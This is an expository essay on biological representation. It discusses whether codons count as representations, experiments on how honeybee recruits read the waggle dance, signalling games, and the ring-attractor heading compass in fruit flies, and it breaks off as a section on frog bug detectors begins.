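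An arbitrary code need not be random. Codons for the same amino acid tend to be similar, and usually differ only in the last base. Hayes, in *Ode to the Code*, points out that if codes can change, natural selection may have improved them. So the early theorists may have been right to expect a good code but wrong about what made it good. Comma-free codes would have kept the reading in step, but cells do that by starting in the right place. The new bacterial codes show that chemical affinities aren't needed to maintain the assignments now, but they don't settle whether such affinities influenced the first ones.

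### Whether a codon represents anything

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is representation. Godfrey-Smith thinks that talk of a code helps explain how cells put amino acids in order. Genes and proteins are different kinds of molecule, the elements of one correspond to elements of the other, and the rule that connects them is arbitrary. But he argues that genes code only for the sequence of amino acids, not for the shape a protein folds into, let alone for camouflage or cooperation.

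Genes affect such traits, but an effect of a message isn't always part of its content. In Godfrey-Smith's example, someone who orders an extra-large pizza, knowing that this will make the delivery late, has not ordered a late delivery.

He also imagines organisms whose genes are made of protein. Each gene is a sample of a protein the cell needs, and small connector molecules copy it by matching each amino acid to another of the same kind. These genes don't code for anything, because a sample of a protein doesn't stand for the protein. The organisms could still develop, inherit traits and evolve much as real ones do. If so, coding is a detail of how cells make proteins, and it doesn't explain why genes matter for the rest of the organism.

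The strongest reply comes from philosophers who argue that natural selection gave DNA the function of passing information between generations, and that DNA can therefore represent whole traits. Godfrey-Smith objects that the account of protein synthesis works whatever the evolutionary facts were. That is true, but it doesn't answer people who think DNA has a second kind of content, and Godfrey-Smith admits his argument isn't decisive.

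Even if they are right, nobody could find this second mapping the way Nirenberg found the first. The extract adds phenylalanine at UUU whatever the rest of the message contains. No stretch of DNA makes a similarly fixed contribution to camouflage, because its effect depends on other genes and on the environment.

Stegmann disagrees with Godfrey-Smith about arbitrariness. He found that scientists in the 1950s used "code" even for schemes like Gamow's diamonds, in which an amino acid's shape determined where it went. He argues that the word was apt because the mapping lets one sequence generate another, as Morse code does, and that using it did not commit anyone to the view that molecules have meanings. He seems right about the word, but arbitrariness still matters to anyone trying to find the mapping. An arbitrary mapping can't be worked out from the chemistry of codons and amino acids alone,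 so investigators had to study the molecules that connect them.

A codon also doesn't clearly meet the requirement that a representation can be wrong. UUU is more like an instruction than a report. The machinery can carry it out badly, as the extract did when it added leucine. But if a mutation turns UUU into UCU and the cell adds serine, the translation is correct according to the code. Calling the gene wrong requires a standard that the codon table doesn't supply, such as the ancestor's sequence or the protein's function.

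### What the table leaves out

By the late 1960s, biologists could find where reading starts in a stretch of RNA and write down the chain of amino acids it encodes. They could not predict from the chain how it would fold, or from the codon table when a cell would make it.

The table also implies that synonymous codons are interchangeable, and researchers have tested this on a large scale. In 2025 the Cambridge laboratory produced Syn57, an *E. coli* strain that uses 57 codons. The team eliminated four of the six serine codons, two of the four alanine codons and one stop codon, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *Syn57 represents a new chapter in the genetic code of life*. This took more than 101,000 substitutions in a genome of about four million bases. Every substitution replaced a codon with a synonym, so Syn57 uses fewer codons than ordinary *E. coli*, but none of them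 has a new meaning.

The bacteria lived, which is roughly what the table predicts. But in some regions the changes didn't work or slowed the bacteria's growth, and the team had to adjust them. In some places two genes overlapped, so a harmless substitution in one could change the amino acids in the other. In others, the choice of synonym at the beginning of a gene affected how much protein the cell made. Chloroplasts, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis, may tolerate more of these changes. Mordaka, Clouston and colleagues (2026), in *Chlamydomonas chloroplast genes tolerate compression of the genetic code*, removed 13 codons from several important genes that make up about a fifth of the protein-coding sequence in an alga's chloroplast, and every strain could still photosynthesise.

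## The honeybee dance and the bees that read it

A honeybee can send her nestmates to a field with no food in it, whereas it is hard to say how a codon could be wrong. *Dance Language* (Visscher, 2003) describes what happens when someone leaves a saucer of honey outdoors. A bee may take hours or days to find it, but large numbers arrive soon after her first visit. People have inferred since at least Aristotle's time that the first bee recruits the others. The zoologist Karl von Frisch found that she dances on the comb when she gets home, and that a person watching through glass can work out from the dance where she has been.

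Nobody designed this code, but it has an obvious consumer, the bees that follow the dancer around the comb and then fly out. Biologists argued for years over whether those bees read the dance.

### From a dance to a place

A forager returning from a distant source runs straight across the vertical comb, wagging her body from side to side and buzzing. She circles back to where she started, runs again, and circles back on the other side, so that her path makes a figure of eight. In his Nobel lecture, von Frisch (1973), in *Decoding the Language of the Bee*, explains how the straight run indicates a place. On the dark comb, straight up stands for the direction of the sun. If the food is 40° to the left of the sun, she runs 40° to the left of the vertical. The run also lasts longer for more distant food, from about half a second at 200 metres to about four seconds at 4,500. With clockwise angles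 counted as positive,

bearing of food = bearing of sun + angle of run from vertical

distance of food = f(duration of run)

Suppose it is noon in Munich, with the sun due south at a bearing of 180°, and a bee makes one-second runs 40° to the left of vertical. The food is then at a bearing of 140°. If distance rises evenly with run time between von Frisch's two values, one second stands for about 800 metres, which puts the food about 510 metres east and 610 metres south of the hive. If she is still dancing when the sun has moved 15° further west, she will run 55° to the left of vertical to indicate the same place.

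The function f depends on the environment. Egelhaaf and Lindemann (2025) report in *Path integration and optic flow in flying insects* that duration rises roughly linearly with distance, but more steeply in some environments than in others. Bees judge how far they have flown by how much scenery moves past them, and researchers can exploit this with a narrow tunnel lined with a random black and white pattern. According to Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025) in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, a bee that has flown six metres through such a tunnel dances as if she had flown several hundred. Her dance is wrong if the run stands for distance but right if it stands for the amount of scenery, though either way it would mislead a recruit who flew over ordinary countryside.

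### The case for smell

American biologists led by Adrian Wenner accepted that people could read direction and distance from the dance, but denied that bees did. They thought recruits found the food by smell alone. If so, the dance would be like the overall firing rate in Marom and colleagues' robot, which an observer could use to tell which side an obstacle was on, but which played no part in the steering.

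Von Frisch's own earlier work made this quite plausible. He had scented a feeder beside the hive with peppermint oil and set out bowls with various scents in the meadow. Within minutes, recruits appeared at the peppermint bowls in the meadow and ignored the lavender, fennel and thyme. He had also found that a bee returning from linden blossom roused only the bees that usually visited linden, not those that visited robinia.

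To test whether recruits used the direction in the dance, Karl von Frisch trained numbered bees to a feeder 600 metres away and laid out a fan of plates 50 metres closer to the hive. The plates carried the same scent as the feeder but no food. To test distance, he placed plates in a line from the hive to well beyond a feeder two kilometres away. In both tests, recruits searched close to the direction or distance the dances indicated. But the feeder also lay in the indicated direction and had real food and many regular visitors, so smells from it could have drawn the recruits.

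Another of his experiments is harder to explain by smell. With a feeder 230 metres away, he turned the hive on its side and screened off the sky, so the dancers had neither gravity nor the sun to orient by. They danced in all directions, and large numbers of recruits visited scented plates on all four sides of the hive. He then turned the hive upright and changed nothing outside it. Within ten minutes the recruits were flying towards the feeder and had stopped arriving at the plates on the other three sides.

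This is good evidence that the dance matters. Still, von Frisch compared an orderly dance with a confused one, and the orderly dance sent recruits to the place where the food was. A decisive test would use the dance to send recruits somewhere no forager had been.

### Sending recruits to the wrong place

In *Honey bee recruitment* (1975), James Gould made dancers and their followers use different references for the same dance. A honeybee has three simple eyes on top of her head, besides her two large compound eyes, and they affect how sensitive she is to light. If a bee on the comb sees a bright enough lamp, she treats it as the sun and measures angles from it instead of from the vertical. Gould painted over the dancers' simple eyes. They then ignored a lamp that was bright enough for untreated bees and kept dancing by gravity, while their untreated followers measured the dance's angles from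 the lamp.

Suppose the food lies directly towards the sun, so a painted dancer runs straight up, and the lamp shines from 60° to the right of vertical. (These angles are invented.) A follower who takes the lamp for the sun sees the run pointing 60° to its left, so she should leave the hive and search 60° to the left of the real sun. If Gould moves the lamp to 30° left of vertical, the same dance should send her 30° to the right of the sun. If she relies on the smell the dancer brought home, moving the lamp should not change where she searches.

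Gould set traps at several sites and counted the recruits that arrived. Most came to the sites that matched their own reading of the dance. When he moved the lamp, the recruits shifted to match, while the dancers kept visiting the same feeder.

A person measuring the dances from the vertical would have located the food correctly throughout, while the bees went elsewhere. Gould changed how the recruits read the dance but left the dancer's mapping alone, much as exchanging two neurons' labels would change what the robot's program read without changing the firing rate. The recruits were wrong in a definite sense, because they correctly applied the rule that bees normally use but started from a false sun.

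Wenner kept defending the smell hypothesis, and Gould's dancers did still bring smells home. Axel Michelsen and colleagues replaced the dancer with a brass model coated in beeswax, with a vibrating piece of razor blade for wings. A computer moved it through the dance, and it released drops of scented syrup. The model had never visited a field, yet recruits searched mostly in the direction it indicated. It was less effective than a live bee, but the experimenters could alter one part of the dance at a time. They found that followers took direction from the wagging run and not from the rest of the figure. Gadagkar recounts the dispute in *The Honeybee Dance-Language Controversy: Robot Bee Comes to the Rescue*.

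Traps record only the bees that reach them. In *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) tracked recruits in flight by radar, using a tiny transponder on each bee's back to return the signal. The recruits flew fairly straight in the direction indicated by the dance, for about the right distance, and then wandered, searching for the food. This helps explain why recruits often took much longer to arrive than a direct flight would take, a delay Wenner had treated as evidence that they weren't using the dance.

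Smell matters most in that last stage. In *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), only 3 of 47 recruits released at the hive landed on an unscented feeder. But smell can't replace the dance. *Network-based diffusion analysis reveals context-specific dominance of dance communication in foraging honeybees* describes experiments on four colonies with two feeders that smelled identical. When the researchers stopped supplying one feeder, its regular visitors could be recruited to the other, which they had never visited. Following dances was crucial to finding it.

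### An instruction or a location

A recruit could get either an instruction from the dance ("Fly 384 metres at a bearing of 60°") or a description of a location ("There is food 384 metres from the hive at a bearing of 60°"). If she starts at the hive, she does the same thing in either case, so watching her doesn't show which one she got. The two would lead to different flights if someone carried her elsewhere before she set off.

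The feeder in the 2023 study stood about 330 metres east and 190 metres north of the hive. A recruit released 600 metres due east of the hive will fly further east if she has only a flight instruction, and will end up 600 metres from the food. If she knows where the food is and can tell where she is, she should turn back and fly about 330 metres north-west.

Riley and colleagues had already moved some of their recruits. These bees flew as the dance directed, towards where the food would have been if the hive had moved with them. This supports the view that the dance gives an instruction, at least for the first part of the flight.

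Wang and colleagues captured recruits as they left the hive, carried them in a dark box to one of five sites, and tracked them for the whole flight. The bees knew the area but had never found food at the feeder. They too began by flying roughly in the danced direction, though more slowly and less directly than recruits released at the hive, and those released east of the food ended this part of the flight early. Surprisingly, when they began to search, some came closer to the real food than to the place where a plain instruction would have taken them. The shares were 17 and 28 per cent at the two sites roughly west of the food, and 45, 69 and 94 per cent at the three sites east of it.

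The researchers also looked for sustained runs towards the food at any point in a search. More than half of the recruits in every displaced group made at least one, compared with 82 per cent of those released at the hive. Recruits from a distant hive, who did not know the area, made such runs in 38 per cent of cases at one site and never at another. Wang and colleagues conclude that the dance gives recruits both a flying instruction and a location they can approach from anywhere they know.

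The evidence for a location is weaker than the 94 per cent figure suggests. For a bee released east of the food, the hive is also to the west, so a recruit who gave up and drifted towards home would tend to approach the food on the way. The researchers left out the final straight flights home, but a bee can drift homewards while still searching. The bees from the distant hive don't rule this out, because they didn't know where this hive was. Bees from the same hive that had followed a dance for some other place would make a better control. However, one recruit flew to where the instruction led, came back, and then twice headed due north, which was not the way home, to the real food. A few clear cases like hers would persuade me more than the group averages if the researchers decided beforehand how to count them.

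The argument over whether bees have maps is older than this experiment. In *Reply to Cheung et al*, Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) defended the idea against critics of their earlier study, which used anaesthesia to shift bees' internal clocks. More recent work on the dance has tested smaller parts of the claim.

Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, trained dancers to fly north along a gravel road to a feeder. They released recruits at the hive, beside a similar road, or on open grass 185 metres from that second road. All 21 recruits at the hive made an initial straight flight, as did 19 of 24 at the second road and 12 of 21 on the grass. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. Their searches differed more clearly. Recruits at the second road searched along it about as directly as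 those from the hive, while recruits on the grass mostly stayed near the release site. The researchers think that recruits combine the dance with their memory of the area and expect to see a road. They argue from control flights that bees don't simply follow any road they see.

Hadjitofi and colleagues made bees start their journey with a two-metre detour through a tunnel, then filmed which way they turned when they came out. The training feeder was 12.4 metres away, inside a patterned tunnel. After a 45° detour, a bee resuming the danced direction should turn back by 45°, while one aiming for the food's location should turn back by 52°. Bees did turn back towards the food, but their headings varied too much to separate predictions only 7° apart. Some experienced foragers, tested with several detours, seemed to converge on one spot, which favours the idea that they were aiming for a location,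 but Hadjitofi and colleagues say they would need more examples to establish this.

Even a clear result of that kind could be explained without a map. A bee that keeps track of her own movements can subtract the detour from the vector given by the dance and fly the remainder. Recruits carried in a dark box can't do this, so if they do steer for the food, they must recognise something about where they are.

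The 2025 road study describes the dance as carrying "only vector information", with the recruit's memory supplying the rest. Menzel (2023), in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, similarly writes of two sources of information. Two sources seems a better description than two messages. A distance and bearing from the hive are enough to mark a place on a map if the recruit has one, so the dancer need not add anything. Even a complete record of the dances could not settle the question, because the answer depends on what recruits can do with them. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who uses the dance as an example in her theory of content, thinks such a signal can both describe and instruct.

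### How a code can arise without a designer

In the honeybee dance, "up" stands for the sun, though bees never agreed that it would. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis used a simple game to explain how a signal can keep its meaning without explicit agreement. Brian Skyrms later showed that evolution or trial and error can establish the meaning in the first place.

In the smallest version, food is either north or south of a nest, with equal probability. A sender sees which and gives one of two signals, A or B. A receiver sees only the signal and flies north or south. Both get 1 if the receiver finds the food and 0 if not. Neither signal means anything at the start. Their average payoffs depend on what each of them does:

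| Sender | Receiver flies north on A, south on B | Receiver flies south on A, north on B | Receiver ignores the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for north, B for south | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| B for north, A for south | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Same signal every time | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Two combinations succeed every time, and one is the reverse of the other. Once a pair settles on either, neither partner can gain by changing alone.

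To see how a population might settle, suppose that a share p of its members use the first code, both as senders and as receivers, and the rest use the second. They meet at random, so someone with the first code succeeds with probability p and someone with the second with probability 1 − p. If each type reproduces in proportion to its success, the share in the next generation is

p′ = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

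If 60 per cent of the population starts with the first code, its share rises to 69, 84 and then 96 per cent. If 40 per cent starts with it, it disappears just as fast. At exactly half, the two codes stay balanced until chance favours one. Nothing about A suits it to north, so anyone who wants to know what A means has to find out which code this population ended up with.

By the end, A also carries one bit of information about where the food is. As with smoke and fire, carrying information isn't enough to make any signal wrong. If senders make a mistake one time in ten, A raises the chance that the food is north to 0.9. The receiver keeps responding to A in the same way because of the cases in which that response leads to food. The tenth signal counts as a mistake because this time the response doesn't lead to food.

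Honeybees could presumably also use a mirror-image code, in which straight down stood for the sun, as long as dancers and followers both used it. But some of the dance may not be arbitrary. When von Frisch laid a comb flat in the open, the dancers pointed their runs directly at the food. The dwarf honeybee, *Apis florea*, normally dances on the flat top of its comb, and its dances become disoriented if it is forced onto the vertical side. Von Frisch thought that the horizontal dance was the older form. If so, bees needed a rule linking the sun to gravity only once they began to dance on vertical combs in the dark.

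The game is also simpler than real signalling in ways that affect the result. If food is in the north nine times out of ten, a receiver who always flies north succeeds 90 per cent of the time without listening, and a population can get stuck ignoring the signal. Since each state calls for exactly one act, signal A can equally well mean "the food is north" or "fly north", as Lewis recognised. Separating the two meanings requires a case in which the same state calls for a different act. Researchers create such a case when they carry a recruit away from the hive.

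## The compass in the fly's brain

A honeybee recruit can't fly 40° to the left of the sun unless her brain keeps track of which way she is facing. In 1990 Taube, Muller and Ranck described neurons in rats that are now called head-direction cells. Each one fires when the rat's head points in a particular direction, such as north-east, wherever the rat is standing, and keeps doing so in the dark. Fruit flies have a similar system. Biologists have recorded its activity, used light to move that activity, mapped its wiring, and found cells that use it for steering.

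### How a ring of neurons can hold an angle

An animal's senses don't usually measure its heading directly, so without landmarks it has to add up its turns. Its brain needs a memory that holds an angle while the animal stands still and changes it by the right amount when the animal turns. Skaggs and colleagues in 1995 and Zhang in 1996 modeled networks that could do this. Neuroscientists call these networks ring attractors.

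Imagine neurons in a circle, each with its own angle. The circle need not be visible in the brain, because it can exist purely in the pattern of connections. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits the ones further away. If a few neighbours become active, they keep one another going and silence the rest, so the ring settles into a single "bump" of activity. In a simple version, the firing rate r_i of the neuron with angle α_i changes according to

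τ dr_i/dt = −r_i + f(Σ_j w(α_i − α_j) r_j)

Without input, the neuron's activity dies away over a time of about τ. The function f turns input into firing. The connection from neuron j to neuron i has strength w, which depends only on the difference between the two neurons' angles. If a bump centred at 90° can sustain itself, an identical bump centred at 137° can too, so a ring with enough neurons can hold any angle.

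Tanaka and Portugues, in *Plastic landmark anchoring in zebrafish compass neurons*, describe how an early model moves the bump. It has two additional rings of neurons, one that pushes the bump clockwise and one that pushes it the other way. Signals about how fast the head is turning switch on one or the other. If the animal turns at speed ω, the bump's position φ changes at the rate

dφ/dt = gω

where the gain g should be 1. If g is 0.9, a full turn moves the bump by only 324°, and after five turns in the same direction it is half a circle out. The model therefore also has visual neurons that detect landmarks and pull the bump back into place.

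### A bump that turns with the fly

Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, found a bump of this kind in the fruit fly. They held each fly's head still under a microscope while it walked on a ball floating on air. When the fly turned, a vertical stripe moved around the surrounding screen, as if the fly were turning in front of a fixed object. As the fly walked, they imaged its "compass neurons", which carried a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. Each of these neurons receives input in its own wedge of the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the centre of the brain.

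The researchers divided the doughnut into 16 wedges, 22.5° apart. The 15 flies typically had a single bump, about 82° wide, that moved around the ring as the fly turned. To locate it, the researchers treated the brightness F_k of each wedge as an arrow pointing in that wedge's direction α_k, and added the arrows:

φ = direction of Σ_k F_k (cos α_k, sin α_k)

When the screen showed a scene with several features, there was still one bump of about the same width, and two identical stripes on opposite sides also produced just one. This suggests that the bump was not simply a picture of the stripe. If the stripe jumped, the bump followed it, though sometimes slowly. In darkness, the bump kept moving with the fly's turns but gradually drifted. When the fly stood still in the dark, the ring could keep the bump's position for more than 30 seconds. Even if the glow had faded, the bump reappeared in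 the expected wedges once the fly moved again. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes a second population of neurons that carries the fly's turning speed and shifts the bump, much as the extra rings do in the models.

These recordings fit a ring attractor, but the compass neurons might only have been copying activity from somewhere else. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this in tethered flying flies whose compass neurons also carried a light-sensitive protein. When they aimed a laser at one part of the ring, a new bump formed there and the old one faded. When they switched the laser off, the new bump settled at a natural size, then stayed in place for several seconds or drifted slowly around the ring. If the neurons had only competed with one another, without special links between neighbours,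 the bump could have jumped to distant parts of the ring.

Kim and colleagues also used the laser to test how far excitation spreads around the ring. If it spread broadly, moving the bump by 180° would take a stronger stimulus than moving it by 90°. They found no significant difference in the strength needed, which suggests that the neurons excite only close neighbours and inhibit all the others about equally.

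### What recordings alone can recover

The fly's compass neurons form a ring that is visible under a microscope. In mammals, the connections between head-direction cells are much harder to study, and *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* reports that nobody had yet measured their pattern. Researchers can still look for a ring in the cells' activity.

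Suppose four cells, A, B, C and D, prefer four different compass points, and each responds a little to the directions on either side. In recordings, A is often active together with B and D, but never with C. Someone who has never seen the animal can work out from these overlaps that the cells form the loop A–B–C–D. But A could be north and B east, or A south and B west, or the order could run the other way round. Eight of the 24 ways to assign the compass points to the cells keep neighbours together, and the recordings fit all eight equally well.

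With more cells, each moment of activity is a point in a space that has one axis per cell. If the cells jointly represent one angle, the points lie along a closed loop, and an algorithm can find the loop and measure how far along it each point is. Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) recovered a ring in this way from recordings of mice, without using the animals' headings. The recovered angle θ' matches the real heading θ only up to

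θ' = ±θ + c

The offset c determines which point on the ring is north, and the sign determines which way is clockwise. Both have to come from outside the recordings, for example from a camera that films the mouse. Longer recordings of the same cells would not help, because turning or flipping the whole ring leaves every overlap between cells unchanged.

Even this formula assumes that equal distances along the loop stand for equal angles. If we know only that the points form a loop, any continuous stretching of the angle fits equally well. In Seelig and Jayaraman's experiment, for example, the screen covered only 270° around the fly, but those 270° were spread over the full 360° of the ring.

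A loop also doesn't identify which variable the cells track, since cells that tracked the time of day or the phase of an animal's stride would produce one too. More complicated shapes narrow the possibilities but leave similar gaps. Grid cells fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves across a floor. The pattern repeats in two directions, so it takes two independent angles to specify a position within one repeat. The possible pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Gardner and colleagues (2022) found a torus in the activity of grid cells. A point on this torus gives the animal's place within one repeat, but not which repeat the animal is in or how many centimetres wide a repeat is.

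Interventions can remove some ambiguities of this sort. Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* that, for a broad class of models, interventions can separate variables that recordings alone leave mixed together, though the scale and zero point of each variable remain undetermined.

### How each fly sets its own offset

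The value of c differs from fly to fly. When the stripe is straight ahead, the bump may be at the top of the ring in one fly and at the bottom in another. In *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network*, Fisher, Lu and colleagues recorded from 73 compass neurons in 68 flies while flashing a bar at random positions. The bar inhibited nearly every neuron at some positions and not at others. When they recorded from two neighbouring neurons in the same fly, the neurons responded to neighbouring bar positions. Across flies, however, a neuron's place in the ring did not predict which bar positions inhibited it. A researcher who knows which neuron she is recording from therefore still has to test that fly to find out which direction the neuron represents.

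The offset appears to come from learning. Visual neurons called ring neurons each respond to features in one part of the visual field, and each can inhibit all the compass neurons. In the model from *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes* (Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues, 2019), a connection weakens when its ring neuron and compass neuron are active together, and strengthens when the compass neuron is active alone. Suppose the sun is on the fly's left while the bump is at wedge 5. The ring neurons that respond to a sun on the left gradually stop inhibiting wedge 5. The next time the sun is on the left, wedge 5 receives the least inhibition, so the bump settles there.

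Kim and colleagues tested this by imposing their own offset. They used a laser to move the bump through eight positions around the ring, and moved the scene with it to keep the angle between them constant. After five minutes, they gave the fly control of the scene again, and the bump kept the new offset. The procedure had no such effect in darkness or in flies without the light-sensitive protein.

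They could also reverse the sign in the formula by pairing the bump with a scene that moved the wrong way. Afterwards, the scene drove the bump backwards around the ring. In their simulations, signals from the fly's own turning eventually corrected the reversal, but the experiments were probably too short to show whether this happens in a real fly.

A fly can learn an offset for the whole ring without seeing the scene from every side. Six of ten flies did so after the laser had moved the bump through only half the ring, and seven of twenty did so after it had moved the bump through only 60°. This is probably because the turning signals carry the bump into wedges the training never reached, and the fly can then learn which part of the scene goes with each of those wedges.

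Ambiguous scenes can make the offset unstable. Fisher and colleagues let flies walk for 20 minutes between two identical bars on opposite sides, and the bump switched between two offsets about 180° apart. When they removed one bar, the original offset often returned immediately, but in about half of the experiments the offset kept switching for several minutes or settled at a new value.

Vertebrates may use a similar rule. Tanaka and Portugues (accepted November 2025) studied zebrafish larvae surrounded by a virtual scene. In 15 of 25 fish, head-direction cells tracked the scene significantly better than chance, with offsets that differed from fish to fish. The tracking became less reliable after the larvae spent time in a scene with two suns.

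The gain g can also change. *Synchronized path-integration recalibration but distinct landmark-control dynamics* (2025) describes simultaneous recordings of head-direction cells and place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular place. When visual feedback persistently disagreed with the animal's own movement, both populations adjusted their gain in the same way during forward movement. But the head-direction cells did not show the new gain when the animal stopped and scanned with its head.

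Unlike the codon GAA, a compass neuron does not permanently represent one thing. If someone correctly labelled a neuron "north" for one fly in one setting, the label might be wrong for the same fly an hour later. The order of the neurons around the ring is much more stable, so the population can keep representing direction while the direction each neuron stands for changes.

### The cells that steer

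Even if the bump of activity follows the fly's turns, the fly might not use it. In 2017, Kim and colleagues replaced the natural bump with an artificial one and did not significantly disturb the fly's behaviour. Evidence that the fly uses the compass had to come from the neurons that receive its signal.

*A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* mapped the wiring of the region around the ellipsoid body and identified cells that might use the compass signal to guide movement. PFL3 cells receive a copy of the signal shifted by about 90° to one side or the other, and their wiring suggested that they turn the fly towards a goal. PFL2 cells receive a copy shifted by 180° and send their output to both sides of the brain, which suggested a role in walking forwards.

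Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, looked for brain activity that represents the fly's goal direction. A fly walking on a ball will often keep a constant angle to a bright bar for a long distance, as if steering by the sun. The researchers made the bar jump by 90°, which is equivalent to turning the fly, and selected trials in which the fly then turned back to its old course. The compass bump moved by about 90° when the bar jumped. A second bump, in a group of cells called FC2, stayed where it was, as expected if it represents the goal.

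They then used a laser to place the FC2 bump at one of two positions. The flies walked in two directions that differed by 166° on average, close to the 173° expected from the laser positions. The direction for each position varied from fly to fly, which makes sense if the goal cells use the same offset as the compass.

Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, explain the comparison between heading and goal with arrows. One arrow points in the fly's heading and another towards its goal. One set of PFL3 cells, PFL3R, turns the fly right, and the other, PFL3L, turns it left. Each set rotates the heading arrow by 67.5° in its own direction and adds the goal arrow. Whichever sum is longer determines which way the fly turns. PFL2 cells do the same with a heading arrow rotated by 180°. If both arrows have a length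 of 1, the sums are:

| The fly faces | PFL3R (turn right) | PFL3L (turn left) | PFL2 (turn faster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its goal | 1.66 | 1.66 | 0 |
| 30° left of its goal | 1.89 | 1.32 | 0.52 |
| 90° left of its goal | 1.96 | 0.39 | 1.41 |
| Directly away from its goal | 1.11 | 1.11 | 2.00 |

The full model also passes each cell's input through a non-linear function, but the principle is the same. The last row shows why a fly might need PFL2 cells. When the fly faces directly away from its goal, the two steering signals cancel, so with PFL3 cells alone it could get stuck walking the wrong way.

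Because the circuit uses only the difference between heading and goal, the offset drops out:

(θ + c) − (θ_goal + c) = θ − θ_goal

The fly can steer without knowing which wedge is north, as long as c has not changed since the goal was stored. An observer, however, needs c to read a direction from the ring. The sign does matter to the fly, because if both bumps ran backwards, the difference between them would be reversed and the fly should turn away from its goal. The connections from PFL3 to the steering neurons therefore distinguish left from right, which recordings of the ring cannot do.

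They also determine what counts as an error. If the bump drifts by 40° in the dark, the compass is wrong by 40°, because a fly that steered by it would go off course by that much.

Experiments support most of this account. When Mussells Pires and colleagues activated PFL3 cells on one side of the brain, flies turned to that side in 92 per cent of trials. Activating PFL1 cells, which look similar but are wired differently, had no such effect. The researchers also trained flies to remember the direction of a wind after it had stopped. Flies with the output of some PFL3 cells blocked could keep to fewer of the six directions tested.

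The prediction drawn from the wiring diagram was less accurate for PFL2 than for PFL3, and it took experiments to show this. When Westeinde and colleagues activated PFL2 cells, flies turned, often in an unpredictable direction, and flies that had been walking forwards stepped backwards. The cells were most active when a fly faced away from its goal.

### Whether it represents heading

In most of these experiments the scene moved only when the fly turned or the experimenters moved it, so the fly never got closer to the stripe, however far it walked. This makes it hard to tell whether the bump represents the fly's heading or the angle between the fly and a landmark.

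Suppose a fly faces north towards a tree 10 metres away, then moves 10 metres east without turning. Its heading is still north, but the tree is now 45° to its left. The bump should stay where it is if it represents heading, and move by 45° if it represents the angle to the tree. Mammalian head-direction cells are unaffected by such movements. Kim and colleagues (2019) say that the fly's circuit may not correct for them, which would make it only a "local" compass.

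*Coupled symmetric and asymmetric circuits underlying spatial orientation in fruit flies* describes the bump as representing the direction of the most salient visual cue, and its persistence in darkness as a memory of that cue. The evidence that the bump represents heading is stronger than this description suggests, because the bump forms and follows the fly's turns even in flies that have not yet seen a scene on the ball. But a fly could track its own rotation from an arbitrary starting point without having a compass that worked everywhere.

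In nature, it may rarely matter whether the bump represents heading or the angle to a landmark, because the two would usually change together. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, learning was too slow to tie the compass to nearby objects, so it became tied to distant ones that moved consistently as the fly turned. Moving a few metres doesn't noticeably change the angle to a landmark as distant as the sun. An experiment with a nearby tree could show what the circuit does there, and in that respect the question is only underdetermined. But if the bump moved as the fly passed the tree without turning, it could be described either as representing the angle to the tree or as representing heading incorrectly. Choosing between these descriptions would require knowing what the circuit is for.

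It is also unclear whether the bump represents the direction of the fly's head or its body, because Seelig and Jayaraman fixed the two together. They add that their calcium signal was not precise enough to show whether the bump represents the fly's present orientation or a prediction of where it will soon face.

### How far one tidy circuit can take us

In the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman calls the fly's compass the "clearest, cleanest example" of a neural ring attractor. Such a clear case is worth studying but risky to generalise from. The neurons sit in order around a visible ring, and researchers can find the same types of cell in every fly and switch them on or off. They also knew what to look for, because recordings from rats had identified the variable and theorists had described the bump about twenty years before anyone saw one in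 a fly. Jonas and Kording said that the hard part of understanding an unknown system is thinking of the right structure to test, and much of that work had already been done for the compass.

The principle seems to extend to other animals, though not necessarily with the same wiring. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the compass circuits of the fruit fly and the locust, which are connected differently. Both worked as ring attractors, but the fly's responded faster to turns and the locust's was less affected by noise. In zebrafish, the branches of head-direction cells are arranged so that cells with opposite preferred directions could inhibit each other, as the models require.

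It is less clear how much we can learn from the compass about variables other than direction. We know beforehand that directions form a circle, so finding a ring in the activity is informative. We are much less sure what shape to look for in the activity that represents faces or smells.

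## The frog's bug detector and what exactly it represents

A frog will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it will leap at a dangled scrap of meat or almost any other small moving object. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) described cells in the frog's retina, later known as bug detectors, that respond to small, dark moving objects. Biologists have since learned a great deal about how frogs and toads catch prey, but philosophers still disagree about whether the frog's visual system represents bugs, food or just small, dark moving objects.

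### A speck on a photograph

Lettvin and colleagues recorded from single fibres in the frog's optic nerve, which connects the retina to the brain. Earlier researchers had mostly tested such fibres with spots of light, but Lettvin and colleagues also wanted to use things a frog might eat or flee from. They placed an aluminium hemisphere in front of the frog's eye, attached objects to small magnets on the inside, and moved them with a large magnet on the outside.

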